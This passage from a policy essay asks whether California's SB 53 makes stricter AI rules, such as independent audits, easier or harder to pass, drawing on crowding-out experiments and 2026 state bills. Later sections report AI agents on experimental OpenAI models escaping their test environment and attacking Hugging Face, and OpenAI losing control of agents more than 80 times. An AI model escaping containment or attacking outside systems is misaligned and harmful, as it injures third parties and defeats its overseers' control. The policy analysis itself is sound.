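| 1B, costs of tax emphasised | 399 online | 45.5% | 37.7% |
| 2, green default | 402 online | 45.1% | 26.0% |
| 2, pension default | 400 online | 43.7% | 44.3% |
| 3A, carbon tax | 409 online | 60.9% | 42.5% |
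| 3A, larger social security tax | 401 online | 59.2% | 41.0% |
| 3B, carbon tax | 321 policy-school alumni | 76.3% | 59.0% |
| 3B, larger social security tax | 320 policy-school alumni | 64.4% | 54.4% |
| 4 | 379 online | 69.5% | 60.4% |

Experiment 2 tested whether people simply dislike adopting two policies at once. Some participants could combine the carbon tax with a rule that enrolled employees in a pension plan by default. This did not reduce support for the tax, but the green default cut it by 19 points. A weak measure seems to reduce support for a strong one only when people see both as answers to the same problem. Companies therefore gain from presenting audits as another solution to a problem SB 53 already solves, and advocates gain from explaining that audits address a question it leaves open, such as whether a company's published claims are true.

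Of the six experiments, Experiment 3A is the closest to the legislative sequence. One group decided on the green default first, and 84% adopted it. When this group then decided on the carbon tax, 42.5% supported it, compared with 60.9% of those who decided on the tax first. Considering the tax first did not make people less willing to adopt the default. The results were very similar for pensions, where the default was automatic enrolment in a workplace savings plan.

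The size of the effect is uncertain. The second half of experiment 1B and the green-default part of experiment 2 were almost the same test, but support fell by 8 points in the first and 19 in the second. The difference could easily be due to chance, because each group had only about 200 people. By the usual statistical standard, a test with groups of that size would miss a true fall of 8 points about six times in ten. This probably explains why neither result in experiment 1B was statistically significant by itself. When the researchers combined the environmental experiments, the average effect was 0.30 standard deviations, which is about 15 percentage points when opinion is evenly divided.

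The effect also appeared in Experiment 3B, which surveyed graduates of a public policy school, slightly over half of whom had held a job that influenced policy directly or indirectly. The green default reduced their support for the carbon tax by 17 points, and the pension default reduced their support for a larger social security tax by 10 points. The pension result fell just short of statistical significance in the full sample, but both effects were significant among those with policymaking experience.

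### Telling people how little the weak measure does

Participants in the first experiment rated the green default as slightly more effective than the tax, although the tax would cut emissions far more. The policy-school graduates made the same mistake. The researchers suspected that people wanted to believe the cheap solution would work because the effective one would cost them money.

Experiment 4 tested this. Among participants who considered the green default first, 60% then supported the carbon tax. Another group also considered the default first, but read that it would have little total effect and that most carbon emissions came from other sources. In this group, 72% supported the tax, about the same as the 70% among people who considered the tax first. The information barely changed support for the default itself, which was 79% among those who read it and 82% among those who did not.

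So the warning seems to have removed the crowding out. It also lowered ratings of the default's effectiveness from 3.1 to 2.4 on a five-point scale, while ratings of the tax's effectiveness hardly changed. This fits the idea that people had been overestimating the default.

Another possible explanation is that reading that most emissions come from other sources might increase support for a carbon tax whether or not a green default is available. To test this, the researchers would have needed another group who read this information without being offered the default. If support in that group had also risen by 12 points, the information would simply have been a good argument for the tax, rather than a remedy for crowding out. A minor weakness is that the initial drop in support, from 70% to 60%, was not quite significant in this experiment, although the recovery was.

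Support for the tax fell even among people who already knew that it was the more effective policy, so a false belief about the default was not the whole cause either. Some of these people may have welcomed a way to do something about climate change without paying for it.

Another group in experiment 4 read that the government could use the carbon tax's revenue to cut other taxes, and support for the tax rose to 73%. This suggests that people preferred to rely on the default partly because of the tax's cost. The results of experiment 1B count against this explanation, because the default reduced support by 8 points whether the description of the tax was brief or emphasised its cost. Emphasising the cost itself lowered support by about 26 points.

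The direct cost of an AI audit law would fall on a handful of large companies, and most voters would not notice paying for it. If people prefer weak measures mainly to protect their own money, those measures should reduce support for audits less than they reduce support for carbon taxes. The environmental rules in Malhotra and colleagues' surveys resemble an audit law more than carbon taxes do because they applied to companies, though the questions warned that some of the rules would raise prices or lead to job losses.

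Even so, advocates can use the warning's effect by describing a weak bill's limits when they support it, and this evidence suggests they would lose few supporters by doing so. A senator trying to pass his own bill has less reason to emphasise how little it does. Presenting SB 53 as a landmark may therefore affect the next bill differently from presenting it as a modest beginning, even though both arguments helped to pass SB 53.

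### Evidence that small steps can help

Corporate action can also increase support for a law. Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, give two competing predictions for when a company adopts a contested practice, such as selling only cage-free eggs. People may conclude that the private sector is already handling the problem, or they may first become aware of a problem that the law should address. In their two studies, a company's announcement could increase support for legislation, but the effect depended on people's political orientation.

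The companies in these studies had already adopted the practice that the law would require. The American Bar Foundation's *Public Opinion, Private Governance, and the Influence of Source Credibility* gives the example of McDonald's ceasing to sell eggs from caged hens, which might affect its customers' support for a legal ban on cages. In Malhotra and colleagues' surveys, by contrast, the government rule went well beyond what the companies had volunteered. This difference could explain much of the disagreement. A company that adopts a practice shows that it is affordable, which strengthens the case for requiring it of everyone but does less to support requiring a stricter practice that no company has tried.

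If this is right, SB 53 should make it easier to pass laws that require other developers or companies in other states to publish safety frameworks. It would help less with laws that require audits, which would benefit more if a prominent developer hired an independent auditor and reported no great trouble. Dana and Nadler suggested that legislators use corporate endorsements when informing the public, and an endorsement from a company that had been audited would be especially useful.

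Psychologists have also tested a version of the stepping-stone claim for personal requests. In foot-in-the-door experiments, a researcher asks for a small favour and then a larger one, to see whether people who agreed to the first are more willing to agree to the second. *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure* (Burger, 1999) reviews several processes that might be at work. People who have done a small favour may start to think of themselves as helpful, a process called self-perception, and they may also want to be consistent. But a second request can provoke reactance, which is resistance to feeling pushed.

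A legislator might respond in any of these ways. After voting for SB 53, she may see herself as willing to regulate AI companies and vote for audits partly to stay consistent. Or she may feel that she has already helped the bill's supporters and resent being asked again so soon.

Two meta-analyses in the 1980s pooled the foot-in-the-door experiments. Beaman and colleagues published the first in 1983. The second, *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, found that even under the best conditions, the correlation between receiving the small request first and agreeing to the large one was only 0.17. In two groups of equal size, that would correspond to agreement rates of about 58% with the small request and 42% without it. The technique worked only for requests with a socially worthwhile purpose, which AI safety advocates could reasonably claim to have. The time between the requests made no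 difference, but the delays tested were presumably shorter than the gap between legislative sessions.

A correlation of 0.17 is equivalent to a difference of about 0.35 standard deviations, so this effect is roughly as large as the 0.30 found in the carbon-tax experiments, but in the opposite direction. The two are hard to compare because doing a favour for a stranger is very different from choosing a policy. Tybout, Sternthal and Calder (1983) noted in *Information availability as a determinant of multiple request effectiveness* that asking twice had sometimes increased compliance, sometimes reduced it, and sometimes had no effect.

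Wiener's move from SB 1047 to SB 53 looks more like the reverse technique, door-in-the-face, in which someone makes a large request, is refused, and then makes a smaller one. But the technique probably had little to do with Newsom's decision to sign SB 53. According to *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, it works only when the second request comes soon after the first, and Newsom signed SB 53 a year after vetoing SB 1047. The content of SB 53 and the report of Newsom's own expert group are simpler explanations.

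Research on door-in-the-face requests also shows that stated intentions can differ from behaviour. *The Door-in-the-Face Persuasive Message Strategy* (2012), a meta-analysis covering 35 years of experiments, found a small effect on whether people said they would comply, with a correlation of 0.126. The correlation with what they did was 0.052, too small to distinguish from zero. The crowding-out experiments measured only stated support for a policy. If the same gap exists there, the effect on how people vote or whom they telephone could be much smaller than the effect on their survey answers.

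### From survey respondents to legislators

Malhotra and colleagues studied voluntary programmes. A statute could reassure people more, because companies can't drop it, or it could make further regulation seem more natural. The green default was a government mandate, and it still reduced support for the tax, but no participant in those experiments had lived under the default or seen it fail.

Few of the respondents had the power to pass a state law. The officials surveyed in 2015 were mostly local, such as council members, commissioners and mayors. Only 13%, or about 120 people, worked in state government, and the sample included staff and administrators as well as legislators. The 2016 survey included about 85 people from state government. The response rate was 9% in the first survey and 6% in the second. The invitations did not mention the environment, so interest in the subject is unlikely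 to have affected who replied, but busy and senior people may have been less likely to reply.

Malhotra and colleagues found no large differences between federal, state and local officials in 2015. That is some reason to expect state legislators to react like the other officials, but the surveys included so few officials from each level that they could easily have missed a moderate difference.

An average effect is also a poor guide to how the pivotal lawmaker will act. SB 53 passed the Assembly so easily that a modest fall in the average member's enthusiasm would not have changed the result. The outcome then depended on Newsom's signature. A governor has advisers who have read the existing law, lobbyists who talk to him about it, and his own political plans, so an experiment on hundreds of mayors and council members can't predict what he will do.

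Perhaps the largest difference between these experiments and a legislature is in time and attention. Participants in the carbon-tax experiments saw both measures in a survey of about five minutes, and heard from nobody with an interest in the outcome. A legislator considering an audit bill hears for months from its sponsors, who have good reason to explain what the existing law omits. Experiment 4 suggests that such an explanation can undo crowding out. But opponents will argue that the existing law is enough, and none of these experiments tested what happens when people hear both sides.

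The experiments probably overstate the effect of a weak measure on the public as a whole, because they made all their participants aware of it, while most people follow state legislation loosely if at all. Voters who have never heard of SB 53 can't be reassured by it, and those who follow the subject closely are more likely to have heard that it lacks audits. Crowding out should therefore be strongest among voters who know that California "passed an AI safety law" and little else.

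### How to test the effect for AI

A direct test for AI would not be difficult. Researchers could randomly divide a sample of Californians into three groups and ask all of them whether the state should require independent audits of frontier developers. The first group would answer with no introduction. The second would first read that SB 53 already requires these companies to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The third would read the same description plus a sentence explaining that nobody outside the company has to check whether it follows its framework.

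If crowding out occurs, support should be lowest in the group that read only what SB 53 does. The warning might also raise support simply because it is a general argument for audits. To test for this, the researchers could add a group that reads that no outside body checks the companies, with no mention of SB 53. They would need about 550 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in support from 70% to 62%. A similar survey of California's legislators could not be that large, since there are only 120 of them, but a survey of legislators in many states might detect a larger effect.

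Ordinary opinion polls are less suited to this because answers to whether there should be "more" regulation of AI depend on the rules that exist at the time. Someone who only ever wanted developers to publish safety frameworks would have answered yes before September 2025, and could answer no after SB 53 without having changed her mind. A fall in the poll could therefore mean that the law had satisfied people who wanted only what it provides. A question about a specific further mandate, such as audits, avoids this problem.

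Even with a good question, a comparison of answers from before and after the law would also reflect everything else that happened in between. AI incidents might raise support for audits while the law lowered it. Comparing California with states that had no such law would help. Suppose, with invented numbers, that support for mandatory audits rose from 60% to 66% in California and from 60% to 72% elsewhere. The smaller rise in California would be consistent with the law having lowered support by 6 points. But it could also be because Californians had stronger views on AI companies to begin with, or because voters elsewhere had read about SB 53 and wanted the same for themselves.

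## How companies and officials argue that AI is already regulated

People in the carbon-tax experiments learned about the weak measure from a neutral survey, but in a legislature, people who cite an existing rule are often trying to stop a new one. The rule they cite does not have to be a frontier AI law.

### General law

In a joint letter of September 2025, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet objected to the whistleblower provisions of SB 53. "Current law covers whistleblowing activities associated with AI safety", they wrote, citing as examples a section of the state Labor Code on unsafe working conditions and the federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted the letter at length.

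The letter also shows the limits of those laws. The trade groups wrote that existing protections are "intentionally tied to actions that are illegal". Newsom's expert group had pointed out in June that a company could release a dangerous model in breach of its own safety policy without breaking any law, and an employee who reported this might have no protection. SB 53 covers some of these employees. The trade groups had a legitimate reason to prefer the narrower existing rule, because it gives companies a clearer line, but they didn't show that SB 53 repeated it.

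Duplication was a small part of their case. The committee reprinted objections under five headings, and only those about whistleblowers relied on existing law. The others dealt with the bill's focus on large companies, models that other firms later modify, trade secrets, and penalties and deadlines. Albergotti reported that an analyst for Chamber of Progress, another trade group, made almost the opposite complaint, that SB 53 "penalizes the absence of paperwork, not tangible harm".

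Officials also cite general law, though not always to oppose new rules. While warning OpenAI about the safety of children who use ChatGPT, California Attorney General Rob Bonta said, "All antitrust laws apply, all consumer protection laws apply, all criminal laws apply" (The San Francisco Standard, *California puts OpenAI on notice about ‘serious concerns’ with ChatGPT’s safety*, 2025). An opponent of SB 53 could have used the same sentence to argue that the state needed no further law.

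Newsom made a milder version of the argument when he vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. He accepted that there was a problem to solve and that California had a role. But he also listed work in progress, including federal guidance on national security risks and his own agencies' studies of threats to the state's infrastructure, as "just a few examples of the many endeavors underway". None of these examples was a binding rule for developers. He was asking the legislature to wait for better evidence rather than claiming that the law already covered the matter.

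### Companies' own practices

A company that already publishes a safety framework could argue that no law needs to require one. Anthropic instead cited existing practice in support of SB 53, telling the committee in September 2025 that the bill "would formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". It wanted a law because companies under competitive pressure might otherwise cut back their safety and disclosure programmes.

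An existing practice can be an argument for or against a law requiring it, depending on how likely companies are to keep it up. A law requiring developers to publish a framework would change little and cost little if they would all go on publishing one anyway. But if one of them might stop, the law would prevent it from gaining an advantage over the others by doing so.

Companies can make the same argument about audits, because some already let outside evaluators test their models. But at a California Senate hearing in October 2026, Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, said that auditors were "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies, according to the news outlet CalMatters. His testimony is a reason to doubt that voluntary testing can replace audits that companies can't refuse.

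### OpenAI's letter and the EU code of practice

The best-known statement of the argument is OpenAI's letter to Newsom of 11 August 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*. In it, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, recommended that California "avoid duplication and inconsistencies" with the rules of other democracies (Lehane, 2025).

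He noted that OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for AI developers, which is linked to the EU's AI Act. He wrote that the code "already creates requirements similar to many being contemplated in California". He also cited OpenAI's agreement to work with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, on evaluating what the company's models can do in areas that affect national security.

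Lehane proposed that California treat a developer as compliant with state law if it either signed a framework such as the EU code or made a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency. An agreement to test models for national security risks doesn't by itself require a company to publish a safety framework, report incidents to the state or protect whistleblowers, so a developer with only a federal agreement could have avoided all three duties.

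Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the letter sought to "gut" SB 53, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company had not opposed the bill and had only submitted "comments for harmonization with other standards". The two accounts are more compatible than they sound, because a company can decline to oppose a bill while asking for an exemption from most of it.

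The letter also argues, more convincingly, that federal agencies have classified information and security experts, so they can run tests that a state can't. This is a good reason for California to leave some testing to Washington, but it doesn't explain why a company shouldn't have to tell California about an accident.

SB 53 contains a narrow version of OpenAI's idea. The Office of Emergency Services may designate federal laws, regulations or guidance that companies can follow instead of California's incident-reporting rules. Any it designates must be at least as strict as SB 53 and must aim to assess and reduce catastrophic risk. Companies can therefore avoid reporting the same incident twice. The EU code doesn't qualify because it is not federal.

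In a post introducing the letter, OpenAI (2025) called the alternative to national standards "a patchwork of state rules" that could slow innovation without making anyone safer. The objection here is that state rules would differ from one another, while the complaint in the passage on the EU code is about similar rules. Companies often make these two complaints together, although they call for different remedies.

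### The first law and other states' laws

None of these letters could cite a US frontier AI law as the existing rule, because there wasn't one. Since SB 53, opponents of audits in California have been able to say that developers already have to disclose how they use outside evaluators, and opponents in other states have been able to say that the largest companies already comply with California's law. The 2026 debates over audits were the first real opportunity to use either argument against a further mandate.

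One state's law can also weaken another state's bill, even when nobody calls the bill redundant. New York's legislature first passed the RAISE Act in 2025 with civil penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for repeat offences, far above California's $1 million. Hochul signed it in December on condition that the legislature amend it. The amendment became law in March 2026. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, in *The new frontier*, say it brought New York "neatly into alignment with California" and call this a rapid example of the "Sacramento Effect".

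California's law weakened New York's if Hochul would otherwise have signed a stricter act, but it may have saved the act if she would otherwise have vetoed it. In her signing statement, she also pointed out that New York had kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents than California's, a difference she evidently considered a merit.

### A test for duplication

One way to judge the argument is to ask what more the new rule would require of a company that fully complies with the existing law. If it would require nothing more, the rule repeats a duty. If it would require the same thing faster, in a different form or for more models, the rule varies a duty. If it would require something the company could lawfully leave undone before, the rule adds a duty.

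The test is whether a law would add a duty, even if some companies already do what it requires. A company that already pays for an annual audit would notice little change under an audit law, but without the law it could cancel the audit next year.

A rule that only repeats an existing duty should also add little work. A developer can satisfy two states that require the same contents by publishing one safety framework on its website. SB 53 lets a developer include its transparency report in the system card, a document on a model's abilities and limits that many companies already publish. Anyone who argues that a bill is both redundant and ruinous therefore needs to explain where the extra burden comes from. It could come from a second regulator who interprets the same words differently, or from a second fine for the same mistake.

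Applied to three further rules, the test gives these results:

| New rule | Closest existing duty | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois: an annual independent audit | California: disclose how far outside evaluators took part | Adds a duty. A company can comply with SB 53 by saying that it used none. |
| New York: report an incident within 72 hours | California: report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Varies a duty. A company can meet both by using the shorter deadline that applies. |
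| A requirement to be able to shut a model down | California and New York: publish a safety framework and follow it | Adds a duty. A company can leave shutdown out of its framework. |

The audit that Illinois enacted in SB 315 and the disclosure about evaluators in SB 53 both involve outsiders, but an auditor checks the company, while an evaluator usually tests a model. A developer could invite evaluators to test every model it makes and still have nobody checking whether it follows its own framework. The Assembly took audits out of SB 53 to satisfy opponents but left in the disclosure about evaluators, a change that would have gained opponents nothing if the two were equivalent.

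Requiring companies to disclose any outside evaluation may still make an audit law less valuable, because a company that would be embarrassed to report "none" may hire an evaluator without a mandate. A legislator could reasonably decide that the remaining benefit of an audit isn't worth the cost, without pretending that audits are already required.

Neither state has the stricter reporting deadline in every case. New York gives developers 72 hours, while California gives them 15 days, or 24 hours when someone is in imminent danger. A company can satisfy both laws by reporting within 24 hours in an emergency and within 72 hours otherwise, as long as both laws cover the event and both deadlines start running at the same time. Lawyers could argue that they start at different times because, according to the committee, California's runs from when the developer discovers an incident and New York's,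 in the version its legislature first passed, from when the developer becomes aware of one.

The trade groups had complained that a company might not know all the facts even after 15 days, and a 72-hour report will contain fewer of them. SB 53 partly deals with this by letting a developer amend its report later. CalMatters reported that in November 2026 a new expert panel convened by Newsom recommended cutting California's deadline to 48 hours. If the state does so, a company that designed its procedures around New York's deadline will have to change them again.

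SB 53 requires a developer's framework to describe how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, but does not require the response to include shutting down a dangerous model. The panel recommended requiring developers to demonstrate that they can shut a model down, and allowing state officials to order a shutdown when a company refuses to act. The second recommendation goes even further beyond existing law because it would let the state overrule the company's own response.

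### When different rules are costly

Companies have a stronger case when states regulate the same thing in different ways. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praised SB 53 but raised concerns about what would happen if five or ten more states each wrote their own definition of a frontier model. A Michigan bill, for example, covers any company that spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model, with no computing threshold.

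Imagine a developer that spends $150 million a year on many small models. The most expensive costs $6 million, and none uses more than 10^26 operations. Michigan's bill would cover this company, but SB 53 wouldn't. Another state might use a different test, and the company's lawyers would then have to apply all three tests to every new model.

The burden of compliance depends more on how many different rules there are than on how many states have laws. A company can comply with identical reporting laws in ten states using one internal procedure and ten addresses. But if three states define an incident differently, someone has to check each event against all three definitions before the earliest deadline, possibly while engineers are still trying to contain it. Confusion at that point could do more harm than one would expect from the legal fees alone.

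The financial cost is probably small for the largest companies. If differences between state laws caused a hypothetical $5 million a year in extra legal work, that would be less than 1% of annual revenue for a company above SB 53's $500 million threshold. A smaller company covered by several states' laws might find that cost much harder to pay.

States can avoid conflicts between their laws by copying each other's definitions and deadlines, as New York largely did, unless they have a reason to differ. A different spending threshold may only cause confusion, whereas a shorter deadline creates extra work but gives the state earlier warning. An audit law can avoid conflict by having the auditor check the framework that SB 53 already requires, though legislators should still weigh the burden of the audit against its benefits.

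There is some evidence that a company can use one document to meet several sets of rules. OpenAI signed the EU code in 2025, and by mid-2026 its governance framework described how it reduces the risks defined in California's law, according to the trade publication CIO Dive. OpenAI's ability to write a framework around one state's definitions is relevant because the company had warned Newsom about inconsistent rules. But this was an easy test, because New York had just aligned its law with California's.

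### What changed in 2026

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On 21 August, OpenAI's global affairs team asked California to make SB 53 stricter (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). A year earlier, the company had wanted California to accept compliance with other regimes in place of the state's own rules.

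OpenAI wanted the law to require monitoring of new models during training and evaluation to catch serious incidents, such as a model breaking into a computer system. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. Mandatory monitoring would add a duty rather than duplicate SB 53, which lets each company choose its own precautions.

Monitoring would also make the reporting deadlines more useful. California's deadline runs from the time a developer discovers an incident, so a deadline of 15 days, or even 48 hours, has no effect until someone at the company notices the incident. According to the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack days later.

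OpenAI may have had commercial reasons for its request. It said its own stronger safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", so it would gain if its competitors had to adopt similar ones. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the proposals could form a "moat" around established companies if the rules eventually reached smaller ones. He also thought the protections might be necessary.

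Other statements in 2026 fit the change. OpenAI endorsed Illinois's SB 315, including its audit provisions. On 28 August it wrote to Newsom in support of a bill on children's use of companion chatbots. The letter, OpenAI's *Senate Bill 1119* (2026), says the bill "builds on youth safety measures that OpenAI has long supported". Anthropic had similarly argued for SB 53 by presenting the law as an extension of the company's existing practices.

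On 9 September, according to Reuters, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules. It had already preferred national standards to state ones in 2025, but under its earlier proposal a company could have satisfied California by signing a voluntary code or agreement. A company can support binding national rules partly because it hopes they will replace state laws, so this call doesn't show whether OpenAI wants states to do more.

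All of this evidence comes from one company, OpenAI, which had just suffered an embarrassing failure and had good reason to look responsible. A LinkedIn post also takes much less effort than months of lobbying for a bill, and OpenAI doesn't speak for the many other members of the trade groups that fought SB 53. Even so, the duplication mechanism works only if somebody tells legislators that existing law is enough, and on development safeguards one of the most prominent companies was telling them the opposite. It asked for changes to SB 53 itself, as the stepping-stone claim predicts. However, the attack on Hugging Face is the most likely cause of its change of mind, with SB 53 serving as a convenient law to amend.

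### How far general law reaches

On 16 November 2026 Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the attack. The case tests the claim that general law already covers frontier AI. The complaint's caption cites two laws, neither written for AI. California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the state's public nuisance law covers conduct that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people.

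SB 53 doesn't appear in the caption. It could still be relevant, because the state can use a violation of another statute to show that a business practice was "unlawful."

The state argues that OpenAI assured the public its experiments were under strict control while it tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Not all of these incidents were attacks on outsiders. No court has yet ruled on any of the claims.

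The attack on Hugging Face gives some support to the argument that old laws can handle new technology, because general law may reach further than SB 53 in this case. Under SB 53, losing control of a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could dispute whether the attack met those conditions. The general laws don't require the state to prove that anyone was hurt or that a catastrophe was near.

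The state is asking for penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted 80 violations, the two OpenAI entities named in the suit would owe $200,000 each, or $400,000 in total. If it counted one violation for each of the roughly 700 agents that the state says took part in the attack, each entity would owe $1.75 million. SB 53 allows up to $1 million for a single violation. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, which could be much more.

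A court order could matter more than the money. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, said a judge could make OpenAI monitor its agents better and adopt other safeguards (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). Florida's Attorney General, James Uthmeier, has gone further by asking a court to stop OpenAI from working on frontier models without outside oversight (Tom's Hardware, *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*). If he succeeds, Florida will have something close to an audit requirement without passing an audit law.

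But such an order would bind only OpenAI. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri complained that the California suit singles the company out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. If he is right about the other labs, his complaint also supports a rule that binds all of them.

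Developers also have to wait to learn what general law requires of them. The suit came four months after the attack, and a ruling could take much longer. Until then, no company can be sure what nuisance law requires of its test environments. An audit law or a shutdown requirement would set out companies' duties before anything went wrong.

The deception claim is also limited because it depends on what OpenAI chose to tell the public. A company that promised less would be harder to sue for breaking its promises. SB 53 helps prosecutors apply general law by requiring large developers to publish safety commitments, which can then be compared with their conduct. It also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith.

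The suit may uncover evidence that does not come out under SB 53. Ho thinks that discovery, when each side must hand over documents, could produce a fuller account of what happened. According to the complaint, the extent of OpenAI's violations is still unknown because the company has not been open about them. If that evidence becomes public, legislators could use it to write stricter rules. But as Myrow noted, OpenAI and the state may settle before trial.

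Bonta himself doesn't treat general law as a substitute for new rules. In September 2026, two months before he sued, he and attorneys general from both parties asked Congress to "take immediate action to regulate large scale AI models and developers" (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

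## What state legislatures outside California did in 2026

At the start of 2026, only California and New York had laws on frontier AI developers. Lawmakers in at least seven other states took up frontier bills that year. New York's record helps test whether a state with such a law resists going further, while the other states' records help test whether one state's law makes stricter rules easier or harder to pass elsewhere.

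The table lists the main bills. Most entries come from Steptoe's *2026 State Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's record of selected bills in five states as of 3 August. The label "failed" is Steptoe's. The Illinois votes come from LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session* (Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) lists bills that were pending early in the year, and *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), a review by the startup advocacy group Engine, covers Connecticut.

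| State and bill | Main duties | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Safety framework, incident reports, annual independent audit from 2028 | Senate 52–5 on 21 May, House 110–0 on 27 May, signed 6 July |
| Illinois SB 3312 / HB 4799 | Safety framework, incident reports | Failed |
| Illinois SB 3261 / HB 4705 | Safety and child protection plan, incident reports, audit | Failed |
| Illinois HB 3506 | Safety protocol, risk assessment every 90 days, annual audit | Failed |
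| Illinois SB 3444 | Shield from some liability for developers that publish a safety protocol | Failed |
| New York S 8828 / A 9449 | Rewrites the RAISE Act to match California's law more closely | Final passage 11 March, signed 27 March |
| New York S 10373 | Annual outside check of compliance with the safety framework | Introduced 15 May, failed |
| New York S 10456 | Minimum standards for safety frameworks | Failed |
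| Massachusetts H 5576 / S 3228 | Safety framework, incident reports, annual audit, outside evaluation of models | House 8 July, Senate 24 July, not yet law on 3 August |
| Massachusetts S 2630 | Reproduces California's law | Not law by 3 August |
| Connecticut SB 5 | Rules for frontier developers and chatbots, relaxed rules for testing new products | Enacted |
| Virginia HB 797 / SB 384 | Study of independent bodies that would assess AI systems | Signed 8 April |
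| Michigan HB 4668 | Safety protocol, outside audit | Pending early in the year |
| Nebraska LB 1083, Tennessee HB 1898, Utah HB 286 | Transparency, reporting, child protection plan | Pending early in the year |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) counts Illinois as the third state with a comprehensive frontier law, after California and New York. So none of the bills in Michigan, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah had become such a law by July, and the frontier part of Connecticut's law is probably narrower than the laws in those three states.

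The number of failures in the table overstates the resistance. In Illinois, SB 3312 never came to a vote, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 3312* (2026), but the legislature passed SB 315, which had the same title, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Rachel Ventura, the last senator to sign on to SB 3312, became a chief co-sponsor of SB 315 a few weeks later.

### How Illinois passed an audit law

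SB 315 began in January 2025 as an amendment to the state's Predatory Loan Prevention Act, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026), and had stalled by that April. On 11 May 2026 Senator Mary Edly-Allen, a Democrat, filed an amendment that replaced its entire text with rules for frontier developers. The Senate passed the new version ten days later and the House six days after that. Opponents had little time to organise, and there was little public debate in which to call the bill redundant.

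The House Speaker and the Republican leaders of both chambers co-sponsored the Illinois bill. Its margins look unusually wide for a bill stricter than SB 53, though other AI bills did even better in the Illinois Senate that spring. Governing's *Illinois Moves to Become the First State to Mandate AI Safety Audits* (2026) reported votes of 57–0 on a bill about chatbots and suicidal users and 56–1 on one about automated phone calls.

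The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* mostly repeats the definitions and duties of the California and New York laws. Its main addition is that, from 2028, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the act's rules on frameworks and transparency reports. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, though the developer may require that they be viewed on its premises and not copied. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation of the act and $3 million for later ones, according to the National Law Review (2026).

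The technology trade groups NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and Chamber of Progress opposed the bill. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says they called the audit premature because there were no certified auditors, established methods or agreed safety standards. That is a different objection from saying the bill duplicates existing law. CCIA had cited existing law against SB 53's whistleblower provisions a year earlier, and in Illinois it could have cited SB 53 itself.

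The NYU center thought this argument weak, because the industry has until 2028 to prepare and the auditor only has to check whether a company kept its own promises. The second point is a fair reply to the worry about standards, since an auditor can check whether a company followed its framework without knowing what a good framework looks like. But it also means the audit is limited, because a company can't fail it on a promise that only says what the company may do. The center points out that some existing frameworks contain phrases such as "we may also solicit external expert input".

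Illinois lawmakers mentioned the existing laws as models. They based their bill on the California and New York acts, hoping to create a national standard, according to the Daily Herald's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. Yet the Illinois Senate Democrats quoted Edly-Allen as telling the public that AI was like the "Wild Wild West" with "little to no guardrails in place". By then, the largest developers had been subject to SB 53 for more than four months. If SB 53 had created an impression that the matter was settled, she was unaware of it or saw no risk in contradicting it.

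John Curran, the Senate's Republican leader, called SB 315 "a bold first step" and said legislators would continue to work on the subject. Politicians often say this about new laws, and it doesn't commit them to anything, but Curran was telling colleagues that the work was unfinished.

### Why OpenAI endorsed it

OpenAI's support surprised people who follow state legislation. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* (2026) describes "a sudden change of heart" by a key voice in the debate. The endorsement came in May, two months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so the attack can't explain it, though it may have affected the company's later requests to California.

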